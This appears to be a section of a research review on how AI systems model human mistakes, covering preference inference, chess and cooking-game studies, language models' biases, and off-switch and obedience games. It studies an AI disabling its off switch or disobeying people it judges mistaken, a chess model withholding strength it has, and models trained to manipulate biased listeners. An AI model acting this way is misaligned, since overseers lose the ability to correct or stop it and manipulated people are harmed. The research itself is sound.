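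That is 27 people against 23, so the close match mostly shows that the evidence was ambiguous for both the program and the people. The explanations people gave are more informative. When 120 participants knew that the traveller had accurate information and had chosen the café before, they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. When smaller groups knew neither of these things, they more often mentioned false beliefs or a simple liking for one shop, and the program's three leading explanations were the same as theirs. But the travellers were invented and had no real preferences, so human opinion was the only standard for judging the program, and Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better one.

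They also chose the errors in advance. People have many more biases than these, and it would be convenient if a sufficiently capable AI could discover the rest just by watching people.

### What behaviour can't settle

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observing people's actions is not enough to work out what they want. They divide a person into a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is everything that turns those wants into actions, including biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing.

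Even then, the same behaviour fits all of these descriptions:

- a rational agent whose goal is to do exactly what the person does
- an anti-rational agent with the opposite goal, who always picks the worst option for reaching it
- an agent with no goal at all, whose planner produces these actions whatever the reward

All of them predict every action perfectly, yet they imply completely different things about what would help the person. For any goal, some planner turns that goal into the observed behaviour. The possible harm is large, because whatever the AI does, it cannot rule out a goal by which its conduct falls at least half as far short as the worst possible conduct would. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to the philosopher David Hume's point that facts about what is do not settle what ought to be.

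When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description. Any description of a planner and a reward is enough to generate the person's behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. Each of the strange descriptions in the list consists of that program plus a few extra lines, so it is about as simple as a description can be.

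Adding a minus sign to the reward in the correct description, and another to the planner, causes further trouble. The two cancel out, so the predicted behaviour stays the same, and the program is hardly any longer, but the reward is now the opposite of what people want. Cancelling minus signs would do no harm in a physics theory, because its predictions would stay the same, but an AI that sets out to satisfy the reward acts on the reversed reward itself.

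Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible description of a person is longer than the strange ones, because it has to record what counts as an error and how large each error is. For example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number affect how much people will pay for things, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and it is less convincing because a program that merely reproduces the behaviour has to include these effects too. If brains really contain something like goals and plans, the sensible description might even be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. But its mirror image would still be only a few characters longer, which is a small difference to rely on when choosing wrongly would be so harmful.

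One of their examples is a poker hand. Alice holds a full house, kings over tens, and only four tens would beat her. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. Both explanations fit her call. Reading the procedure in her head would help show whether she used the cards or Bob's manner to estimate her chances. But the parts of a brain have no labels, so someone would first have to work out what each part represents.

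The way around this problem is to make assumptions about people that cannot be learned from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They include assumptions about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. People must share many of them, since they constantly judge each other's motives and often agree. The noisy-choice model assumes that people tend to choose what is good for them. This rules out the anti-rational agent, but the model still gives the wrong answer for the doughnut buyer.

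Asking people what they want also requires an assumption. Unless an observer assumes that people mostly mean what they say, "I wish I'd had the salad" is just more behaviour to explain. A language model has read many such remarks and other people's comments on them, so it probably starts with much better assumptions than the blank observer in the theorem, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that they are right.

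### Learning the errors from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to make as few assumptions about those biases as they could. They describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An AI that knew about the planning fallacy would understand that the student had underestimated the work. An AI that attributed the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

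They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar situations, rather than choosing a bias in advance. The theorem still applies under this assumption alone, because a person could be consistently anti-rational. So they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some tasks.

For some records of human error, it is realistic to assume that we know what people wanted. The junior doctors in the prescribing study surely wanted their patients to get a safe dose, so their wrong doses show how they go wrong. An AI could use that knowledge when it isn't sure what a doctor wants. This is a good theoretical reason to train on recorded human error, if the records make clear what people intended. But the knowledge may not apply far beyond the tasks it came from. Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases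 in different tasks.

They tested the idea on simulated travellers who moved around small maps with rewards and penalties on some squares. Six kinds of traveller (optimal, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, and Naive and Sophisticated discounters) came both with and without random noise. A neural network learned how the travellers planned and inferred what they wanted. The researchers then worked out how much of the available reward someone would collect by planning perfectly for the inferred goals:

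| What the network assumed or learned | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learned the planning, starting from near-optimal | 86.4% |
| Learned the planning from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Learned the planning with neither kind of help | 2.6% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but neural networks of this kind plan only approximately. For the optimal traveller without noise, an exact planning program recovered 98% of the reward, compared with about 87% for the network that had learned from known goals. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighed the gain from learning the biases. Their fuller results are more favourable to learning than that conclusion suggests. The exact program recovered only about 9% when the traveller's one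 flaw was random noise, and it averaged 72% over all 12 travellers.

The last row of the table is what we would expect from the theorem. Without either form of help, the network was the best of all at predicting the optimal traveller's moves on new maps, getting 72% right, but the goals it inferred were nearly worthless. The exact program predicted only 26% of the moves but recovered almost all the reward. The prediction scores are rough, since a traveller often has several equally good moves. Even so, they suggest that how well an AI predicts people's choices is an unreliable measure of how well it understands what they want.

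### When the observer has the wrong model

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much worse an observer is at inferring people's goals when it misreads their biases. They used simulated people because nobody can be sure what real people's true preferences are. They changed the standard equation for planning ahead one piece at a time to produce optimists, people who overestimate their control over events, people who care too little about the future, and people with other biases.

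When the observer mistook a systematic bias for random noise, it could end up with a worse guess than the one it started with. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. An observer that expects only random mistakes concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

When the observer knew the bias, biased behaviour sometimes revealed more about what a person wanted than perfectly rational behaviour did. In the small random worlds that Chan and colleagues tested first, this happened at some setting of every bias except one modelled on loss aversion. Biased behaviour can reveal more because rational people with different goals often do the same thing. A rational person offered a prize or nothing always takes the prize, whether it is worth 1 or 3 to them. Someone who follows the noisy-choice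 formula with β at 1 takes it 73% of the time if it is worth 1 and 95% if it is worth 3, so the observer can infer how much they value it from how often they turn it down.

The same thing happened in a driving simulation. A driver tried to merge between two cars, and an observer tried to infer which of four levels of importance the driver placed on keeping up speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way at all four levels, so the observer learned almost nothing and its probability for the true level stayed at about 25%. A driver who planned only three steps ahead merged if speed mattered little but went off the road to overtake if it mattered a lot. The observer's typical probability for the true level then rose to about 50%.

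The model of the bias didn't have to be perfect. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength, or mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another, often still gave much better results than assuming that people's mistakes were random. However, most of the simulated people had one simple bias each, whereas real people have many at once. The reckless driver's behaviour also reveals more about their priorities only to an observer who knows that the driver is short-sighted, so the results don't make irrationality desirable.

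How accurate the AI's model of a person has to be is still in dispute. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a model can be almost exactly right about how a person behaves and still lead to a badly wrong goal. But the proof relies on the model's errors falling on exactly the actions the observer happens to see, which would be very unlikely. The paper also proves that the expected error in the inferred goal is at most proportional to the error in the model, so better models of people give better estimates of what they want. This second result requires, roughly, that making an option more valuable never makes the person less likely to choose it.

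Hong and colleagues checked this with 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer's estimate of where they were trying to land improved as the researchers made its model of the players less like a near-perfect pilot and more like the real players. This is rare evidence from real people, but the goal the observer had to infer was a single number. The reassuring proof also assumes that the data point to one correct goal, so it doesn't address the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

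Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They found that the standard models, including noisy choice, can be highly sensitive to a mistake about how much a person discounts the future or how the world responds to the person's actions. In their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they found that the noisy-choice model tolerates many other kinds of error, whereas the assumption of perfect rationality tolerates none. Because no model of people will be free of error, they recommend caution and careful checks on the goals an AI learns.

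The two teams partly answer different questions. Hong and colleagues show what to expect on average when their condition holds, while Skalse and Abate want guarantees for the worst case. The worst case seems more important for a superintelligence, because a powerful system could take a slightly wrong goal to extremes. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some environments amplify small errors in a learned goal.

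An observer that judges a person's rationality correctly can still infer the wrong preferences if it is mistaken about which options they were choosing between. Suppose a shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts because they never noticed the cheap one. An observer that assumes they saw both will think they like paying more. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that, in the most extreme case, a mistake about the available options makes the observer update strongly towards the opposite of the person's true goal. People also change how they act as they learn. Earlier attempts to model human error assumed that a person's way of acting stays fixed, according to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), which studies how to infer the goals of someone who is still working out what to do.

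### Knowing an error without making it

Horter and colleagues have applied some of this to language models. One example they use is the Linda problem, which describes a woman who was active in social causes as a student. Most people judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The researchers had a language model estimate whether each human judgement reflected a bias like this, and lowered β for the suspect judgements so that they counted for less. Even when three-quarters of the training judgements favoured the biased answer, the model trained this way chose unbiased answers more often than one trained in the usual way, and it did no worse on unrelated tasks.

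The judgements were simulated, and the questions came from collections in which one answer counts as correct or least biased. Questions of taste or value have no such answer. The method also discounts biased judgements, although an observer who understood the bias might still learn from them, as Chan and colleagues' driving example suggests. In some cases, the language model that looked for bias consistently mistook the sound answer for the biased one. The researchers needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to learn when to reverse its classifications. They solved this small practical case of the minus-sign problem with information from outside the behaviour.

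The successful observers in these studies support the earlier distinction between understanding an error and sharing it. For example, a program can use a 3 in an equation to represent how much a doughnut tempts someone, without being tempted itself.

One advantage of an AI that shares our errors is that it could use itself as a model of us. Suppose an AI had the same wrong idea of gravity as the Lunar Lander players. It would find their steering sensible and correctly infer where they meant to land. But if it took over the controls to help them, it would crash where they crashed. To be useful, the AI needs to know the true strength of gravity so it can fly, and the players' mistaken idea of it so it can infer where they want to land. Training the AI on false physics would give it only the mistaken idea, and leaving gravity out of its training would give it neither. Training it on the correct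 physics, along with records of the players' crashes and where each player was trying to land, could give it both.

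## Do models trained on human mistakes understand people better?

Online chess provides records like those imagined for Lunar Lander, but on a much larger scale. One website has stored over a billion games, blunders included, and nearly all the players were presumably trying to win. A model trained on these games therefore only has to learn how people pursue their goal, not what the goal is. That makes chess a favourable test of the idea that records of human error help an AI understand people.

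### Predicting chess moves

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes Maia, a chess program that looks for the move a person would make, rather than the best move as most chess programs do. It learned from games on Lichess, a website where the average player is rated about 1500. Maia has nine versions covering ratings from the 1100s to the 1900s, each trained on 12 million games between players in one narrow band of ratings.

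The researchers first tested whether a weakened chess program could predict human moves. Websites weaken Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, for casual players by limiting how many moves ahead it searches. With limits of 1 to 15 moves, it matched between 33% and 41% of the moves people played. Every version predicted strong players better than weak ones, and the strongest version was the best predictor even for a fairly weak player.

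Leela learns by playing against itself, and stopping its training early produces weaker versions. No version matched more than 46% of human moves or was particularly good at predicting players of a specific level. Maia matched 46–53%, and each version was best at predicting players close to the level it had trained on.

These results count against the idea that limiting an AI's capacity will make it think like a person. Limiting Stockfish's search made it lose more often, but it didn't lose in the way people do. Trazzi and Yampolskiy also want their caps to make an AI weaker, and the search limit did do that.

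McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also describe a separate network that predicts whether a player's next move will be a blunder, defined as a move that cuts the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. It was trained on 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves, and clearly outperformed simpler methods. A tutor could use such a network to warn a student that a position is harder than it looks.

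The nine versions of Maia did not fit together well. They might predict that players rated 1300 would find the right move, that slightly better players would make a horrible mistake, and that players better still would find it again. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, replaced them with a single model that takes both players' ratings as an input. As the rating went up, Maia-2's probability for the correct move rose steadily in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the original versions. It was also somewhat more accurate:

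| Program | Weakest group of players | Middle group | Strongest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, looking 15 moves ahead | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% |
| Leela, an early version | 40.5% | 44.5% | 48.7% |
| Maia, trained on players in the 1100s | 51.5% | 49.1% | 45.9% |
| Maia, trained on players in the 1900s | 48.5% | 52.3% | 53.2% |
| Maia-2 | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which matched 57.1% of human moves on a test where Maia-2 matched 52.0%. Unlike Maia-2, it takes the previous few positions into account. GPT-3.5, a general language model, matched 53.7% on the same test when given the game so far, so a model can learn a good deal about how people play without a special design.

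Chess players' mistakes depend partly on time pressure, which the board position doesn't show. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a model that also uses the players' clocks. It beat Maia-3 by 1.34 percentage points overall and by 4.92 points when players had almost run out of time. Most of the larger gain disappeared when the researchers scrambled the clock information.

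None of these models comes close to predicting 100% of human moves, and none could, because two people with the same rating often play different moves in the same position. But models trained on records of human play, mistakes included, have consistently predicted people's moves better than models trained to play well and then handicapped.

### What a model knows when it plays badly

When Maia-2 predicts that a beginner will leave a queen undefended, it may have failed to detect the threat to the queen, which would mean it shares the beginner's error. It may instead have detected the threat and predicted that a beginner would miss it, which would mean it understands the error.

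In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which explanation is right. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder when the rating is set low and the best move when it is set high. They then trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the activity inside the model. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy barely changed with the rating, so Maia-2 was representing the threats about as well when it predicted a beginner's moves.

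The researchers then retrained only Maia-2's final layer, which converts the model's internal activity into a move and contains about 8% of its weights. For ratings below 1200, the share of new positions where it chose the best move rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Maia-2 already had most of the knowledge needed for strong play but had learned not to use it when imitating a beginner.

This is good evidence that a model can predict errors while knowing the right answer. It also counts against trying to get a weak AI by training it to behave like a weak person, since a small amount of further training brought out most of the model's hidden strength.

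This evidence is limited because a classifier can find information inside a model that the model doesn't use. The retrained layer was also shown the right answers, so it may have learned some chess from them. Maia-2 had learned from players at every level, whereas a model trained only on beginners' games might lack the knowledge. Jiao and colleagues did not test such a model.

### Playing with a weaker partner

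A model of human error is more useful if it helps another system make better decisions. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a form of team chess. Each team had a strong program and a weak one that could not consult each other, and a coin flip before every move decided which of them would play it. A move that needed a brilliant follow-up was therefore risky, because the weak partner might have to find it.

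The weak partner on both teams was the version of Maia trained on players rated in the 1100s, who are at roughly the 20th percentile on Lichess. The strong partner was Leela on one team and, on the other, one of several programs that took the weak players into account. The most successful of these programs looked two moves ahead, using models of all the other players, and its team won 66.5% of the available points. In ordinary chess against Leela, the same program won only 14%. Another of the new programs won just 0.5% in ordinary chess, but its team also beat Leela's.

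The programs did worse when their weak partner differed from the one they had trained or planned with. Hamade and colleagues used models of 23 individual people as the weak players, but gave the best program only a generic Maia of similar strength to plan with. Its median score fell to 53.3%. Programs trained with Maia as a partner lost when they were paired with a Stockfish weakened to the same strength. All the partners were programs, so the experiment doesn't show how well real people would have followed the stronger player's moves.

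Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested real people in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They start from the idea that an opponent's mistake can only help you in a competitive game, while a partner's mistake in a cooperative game can ruin a plan that depended on them doing the right thing. In one of their examples, an AI picks an option because it expects its partner to respond well and earn the pair 8 points, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1.

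The researchers built a simple version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Both get the same reward. The researchers collected about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They used half of this data to train a model that imitated human players, and the other half to train a second model that stood in for people during testing.

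Agents that had practised only with copies of themselves or with other AI agents played very well with each other but much worse with the simulated person. An agent that imitated human play did somewhat better. The best results generally came from an agent that had practised with the first human model and learned to respond to it. Responding to human behaviour therefore worked better than reproducing it, as we would expect if understanding errors is more useful than sharing them.

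The team then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent. Overall, people scored significantly higher with the agent trained on the human model than with either of the others. That agent was ahead in three of the five kitchens and roughly level with the best alternative in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people learned to work around the difficult agents.

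In one kitchen, an agent that had practised with copies of itself used only the top pot and would stand waiting for soup while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents acted as if everyone would walk in one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the human model used both pots and more often went around people.

The benefit might have come from practising with a less predictable partner, whether or not it resembled a human. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because agents trained with a varied group of AI partners still did badly. But they allowed that enough variety might solve the problem without any human data, and later work has made that look much more plausible.

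### Learning to cooperate without human data

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, used no human data in training. They noticed that earlier methods trained an agent with many different partners, all of whom were trying to maximise the score. Real people may have other preferences. In one of their kitchens, onion soup is more efficient to make because the tomatoes are far away, but some people still prefer to cook tomato soup. An agent that had never met such a partner would drop onions into the tomato soup and spoil it.

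Yu and colleagues gave each practice partner a hidden set of randomly chosen rewards for events in the game, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a dish. They kept the partners that behaved most differently from each other, added some ordinary score-maximising ones, and trained an agent to get a high score with all of them. The agent scored 277.9 on average with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, while agents trained with the three rival methods scored between 15.6 and 23.3.

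The advantage was smaller with people. In tests with 60 volunteers divided between five kitchens, the new agent scored about the same as the other agents in two simple kitchens and higher in a more complicated one. In a kitchen with several kinds of orders, it averaged 382.5 points, compared with about 320 for the other agents. It also put fewer wrong ingredients in tomato soup, and when the volunteers could play as they liked, they preferred it as a partner.

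"Biased" is a little misleading here, because these partners competently pursue unusual goals. Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward can account for it. This is convenient for cooperation, since the agent only has to predict its partner's next move. But it is also a version of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised. A person who keeps grabbing tomatoes may love tomato soup or may have misread the recipe. An agent that treats every mistake as a preference can work smoothly with either person, but it won't correct the one who misread the recipe.

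Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the kitchen as well as the partner in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained several agents to play with copies of themselves in many computer-generated kitchens, and saved versions from early, middle and late in training, so that some were still quite incompetent. They then trained a final agent to cooperate with these saved versions and to predict what would happen next in the game, which depends partly on what the partner does.

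Seventy-three people each played with this agent and five others in two kitchens. They scored highest with this agent, although it had never trained in those kitchens and most of the others had. They also rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating. The researchers could read an estimate of the partner's skill from the agent's internal activity, and this estimate loosely matched how much experience people said they had with the game. In one situation, if its partner was a poor player, the agent helped fill whichever pot would guarantee at least one soup, and if its partner was good, it made a more ambitious choice.

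So an agent can learn to allow for other players' incompetence without seeing a person make a mistake. This doesn't settle whether human data would help, because none of the agents in Zhang and colleagues' human test had trained on human play. Human data is also easier to do without in a kitchen with six possible actions, since half-trained agents will make most of people's mistakes by chance. A half-trained medical AI seems unlikely to write milligrams for micrograms at the rate that tired junior doctors do. For errors like that, developers probably still need records of real people.

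### Language models expect people to be too rational

Language models are trained on far more information about people than any chess program or *Overcooked* agent. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested how well five models could use that information to predict simple choices. They used 9,831 problems from a large psychology study in which people chose between two gambles, such as a sure $5 or a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people answered each problem.

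The standard rational rule is to choose the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability. People follow this rule only loosely. Their choices had a correlation of 0.48 with it, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to reason step by step and predict what a person would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule and about 0.61 with people's actual choices.

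The stronger models generally followed the rule more closely than the weaker ones. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were noisier, and one model sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead of people's, its answers became less rational and closer to the human data.

They then reversed the task. The models saw 47 choices between sets of sweets or electric shocks and judged how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked a particular item. For the sweets, GPT-4o's ranking of the choices had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking. People also tend to assume that others choose rationally, so the model had reproduced a common human mistake. This made GPT-4o sound human but would not have helped it predict what people do.

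One explanation from Liu and colleagues is that editing removes mistakes and bad logic from books and articles, so a model trained on them learns from a tidier version of human thought. If that is right, adding records of human error to the training data should help, and there is some evidence that it does. Liu and colleagues mention earlier work in which Binz and Schulz fine-tuned a language model on the same collection of gambles, and it predicted people's choices about as well as machine-learning models built for the purpose.

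Binz and a larger group took this much further in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They fine-tuned an open language model on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of new participants better than the original model did. In nearly every experiment, it also predicted them better than the models psychologists had designed for that experiment.

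Critics doubt that Centaur works anything like a human mind. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues gave it a short-term memory test in which people can usually repeat about seven digits, and it repeated 256. This is a serious objection to Centaur as a theory of how people think. It matters less to a developer who wants an AI to anticipate human mistakes, but it shows that a model that predicts people well in familiar experiments may not do so in new ones.

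Newer language models may have improved since Liu and colleagues' tests in spring 2024, but the research from 2026 is not especially encouraging. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models that reason before answering are consistently more rational in their own choices. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) tested 28 models on the St. Petersburg game, a gamble with an infinite expected value that people will pay only a modest sum to play. Telling the models to reason like humans eliminated some bizarre answers, but mostly did not change how their answers varied with the details of the game. Both studies used different tasks from Liu and colleagues', so it is still unclear whether the strongest models of late 2026 predict that people will be more rational than they are.

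*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested language models from four companies for biases, using questions that psychologists had designed to reveal them in humans. In the first of one pair of questions, you receive $1,000 and choose between a sure $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. Most people take the sure $500. In the second, you receive $2,000 and choose between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Most people now gamble, although the possible final amounts are the same in both questions.

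On questions about preferences like these, larger and newer models answered more like humans. Claude 2 matched the typical human bias on one question out of six, and the more advanced Claude 3 Opus matched it on four. On questions about beliefs, such as estimating a probability, larger and newer models answered more rationally. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave the rational answer to two questions out of ten, and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten. The models were from 2024 or earlier, so these trends may have changed since.

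Bini and colleagues suspect that the human-like preferences come partly from post-training on people's ratings. If so, developers have already been unintentionally training models to share some human errors. This could be a drawback, because a financial assistant that shares its client's fear of losses will tend to approve the client's worst decisions. Telling the models to think like a rational investor reduced their biases only modestly.

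### Helping and manipulating

A system that can predict people's mistakes can also take advantage of them, as Hamade and colleagues' chess programs did. Their best program's only goal was to win. It used the same calculation of what a weak player was likely to do next to leave its own weak partner in positions it could handle and to set traps for the weak player on the other team. On average, its moves led that opponent to lose an extra 1.38 percentage points of winning chances on the next move.

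The courtroom simulations by Cheng and colleagues are closer than chess to the kind of manipulation people worry about, because chess players expect their opponents to set traps. One model played a prosecutor who gained from a conviction whether or not the defendant was guilty, and another played the court. Small models that practised prosecuting before courts with a variety of human biases shifted the court's beliefs by 2.5–12% more than those that practised only against perfectly rational courts. The advantage held when the court was GPT-5-mini, a model they had not been trained to persuade.

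The court was always a language model, so it's uncertain how well these prosecutors would do with real jurors. Cheng and colleagues note that the same simulations could help lawyers prepare for trial, or test whether a model is dangerously persuasive before its release. But their result supports the worry that practice with biased listeners makes a model more persuasive, and nothing in the training made it more honest.

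Models may also need little information about a person to predict their decisions. According to *Matilda* (2026), an early method for predicting an individual chess player's moves needed at least 5,000 of that player's games, while a recent one called Maia4All needs about 20. Most people who use a chatbot regularly have given it more than 20 examples of how they make decisions.

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that researchers should put more effort into AI that doesn't model people at all. They imagine using an advanced AI to design a city's transit system. If the AI has no model of human psychology and its design looks good to us, the design probably is good. If the AI has a detailed model of what people approve of, the design may look good because the AI used that model to make it convincing. Our inspection is then much weaker evidence that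 the design is good.

They also worried that a small error in a system built around human values might produce something much worse than an error in a system with no information about those values. The minus-sign problem is an extreme example. Another worry was that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer.

The usual reply is that an assistant needs the same knowledge to help people as to manipulate them. To warn a doctor about a likely mistake, an assistant must know when doctors make mistakes, and a malicious assistant could use that knowledge to get a dangerous prescription past a tired doctor. Removing the knowledge would prevent both the warning and the manipulation. Like toxicology, knowledge of human error is dual-use, and people also need it to defend themselves. For example, an AI that checks messages for scams has to know which tricks work on people.

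This reply is correct but incomplete. A manipulator only has to predict what people will do, while a helper also has to know what they want, which observation alone can't settle. Training on records of behaviour teaches a model to predict people more readily than it teaches what they want, unless the records also make clear what people were trying to do.

Kumar and Garrabrant's approach might work for an AI that designs bridges or computer chips, because such an AI has little need to understand the people who use them. It is much harder to apply to a language model, whose training text is almost all written by people and largely about them. Even a careful choice of data might not prevent an AI from learning to predict people. Zhang and colleagues' *Overcooked* agent was trained without human data, yet it predicted its human partners' movements better than chance.

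## Does knowing that people make mistakes make an AI defer to them more, or less?

An AI that can predict people's mistakes can warn them, but it may also conclude that it should ignore their orders. In simple mathematical models, an AI has more reason to let people decide when it is unsure what they want, and less reason when it expects them to decide badly. So the hope that training an AI on human fallibility will help it understand people can conflict with the hope that it will keep the AI under their control.

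### The off-switch game

Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stop people from switching it off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which an AI would not disable its off switch. In their game, a robot is considering an action. It can act at once without human oversight, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants what is best for the person but isn't sure what that is.

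If the person always decides correctly, the robot never loses by asking, because the person will only switch it off when the action would have done harm. This holds even if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good. But a person who makes mistakes might switch the robot off when the action would have done good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

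Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with probability p and −10 otherwise, while switching off is worth 0. The person decides wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Then:

value of acting = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)

value of deferring = 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

When p is above one half, acting is better than switching off, and deferring is better than acting only if e is below 1 − p.

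| AI's confidence that the action is good (p) | Value of acting | Value of deferring if the person errs 5% of the time | If 20% | If 40% | Human error the AI tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 | 4 | 2 | up to 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 7.5 | 6 | 4 | up to 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9 | 7.5 | 5.5 | up to 5% |

The AI's chance of being wrong is 1 − p, so it defers only to people who are less likely to be wrong than that. A superintelligence that was 99.9% sure of its plan would defer only to people who were wrong less than once in a thousand times, and few people are that reliable. When p is below one half, the AI would switch itself off if it didn't ask, so expecting people to make mistakes does less damage in that case.

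Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse a more realistic version in which the action's value can be any number and people err more often when little is at stake. If the AI's beliefs about the value follow a bell curve with average μ and variance σ², then:

incentive to defer = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here s measures how much more likely the person is to allow the action as its value rises, and c is the probability that the person will overrule the AI's best guess. The AI defers when the expression is positive. The expression is higher when uncertainty is greater, and lower when the person's decisions have little to do with the action's value.

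Other versions of the game give similar results. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) also reduces the game to two probabilities, one for the AI's belief and one for the person's rationality. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that five statistics determine what the AI will do, for any pattern of beliefs and human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are imperfectly rational, the AI will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

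Developers could make an AI extremely unsure of itself, for instance by having it treat everything people tell it about their wishes as unreliable. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated something like this, the AI deferred more, but past a certain point it became less useful because it learned too little about what its customers wanted. The loss was larger when the AI had more actions to choose from, which is a bad sign for systems that face complicated decisions.

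All these results assume that the AI's only aim is to achieve what the person wants, though it may not know what that is. The game therefore doesn't show how to align an AI that has other aims. The simple version also assumes that asking the person has no downside and that the AI always picks the option with the highest expected value. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, notes that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to this rule for choosing.

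### Obeying people who make mistakes

If awareness of human error makes an AI less willing to defer, developers could try to build one that simply obeys. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines the disadvantages of doing so. It argues that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident.

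"Should Robots be Obedient?" studies a robot that receives a series of orders, uses reward inference to work out what the person values, and then decides whether to obey. If its model of the person is correct, the best such robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the person is perfectly rational.

In simulations, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best, which corresponds to p rising over time in the worked example. Very irrational people gave it noisier evidence, so it learned more slowly, but in the end it gained more by disobeying them.

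The results changed when the robot's model of human values was incomplete. The simulated person cared about ten features of each action, and a robot whose model left some out disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than it needed to be, but still learned to do as well as possible.

This counts against leaving out knowledge of what people care about. For example, a household robot with no concept of privacy might take an order not to open a diary as a mistake, since nothing in its model explains why anyone would object. The people in these experiments were simulated and their errors were random, but the problem doesn't depend on the kind of error, because any order that rests on a value missing from the AI's model will look irrational to it.

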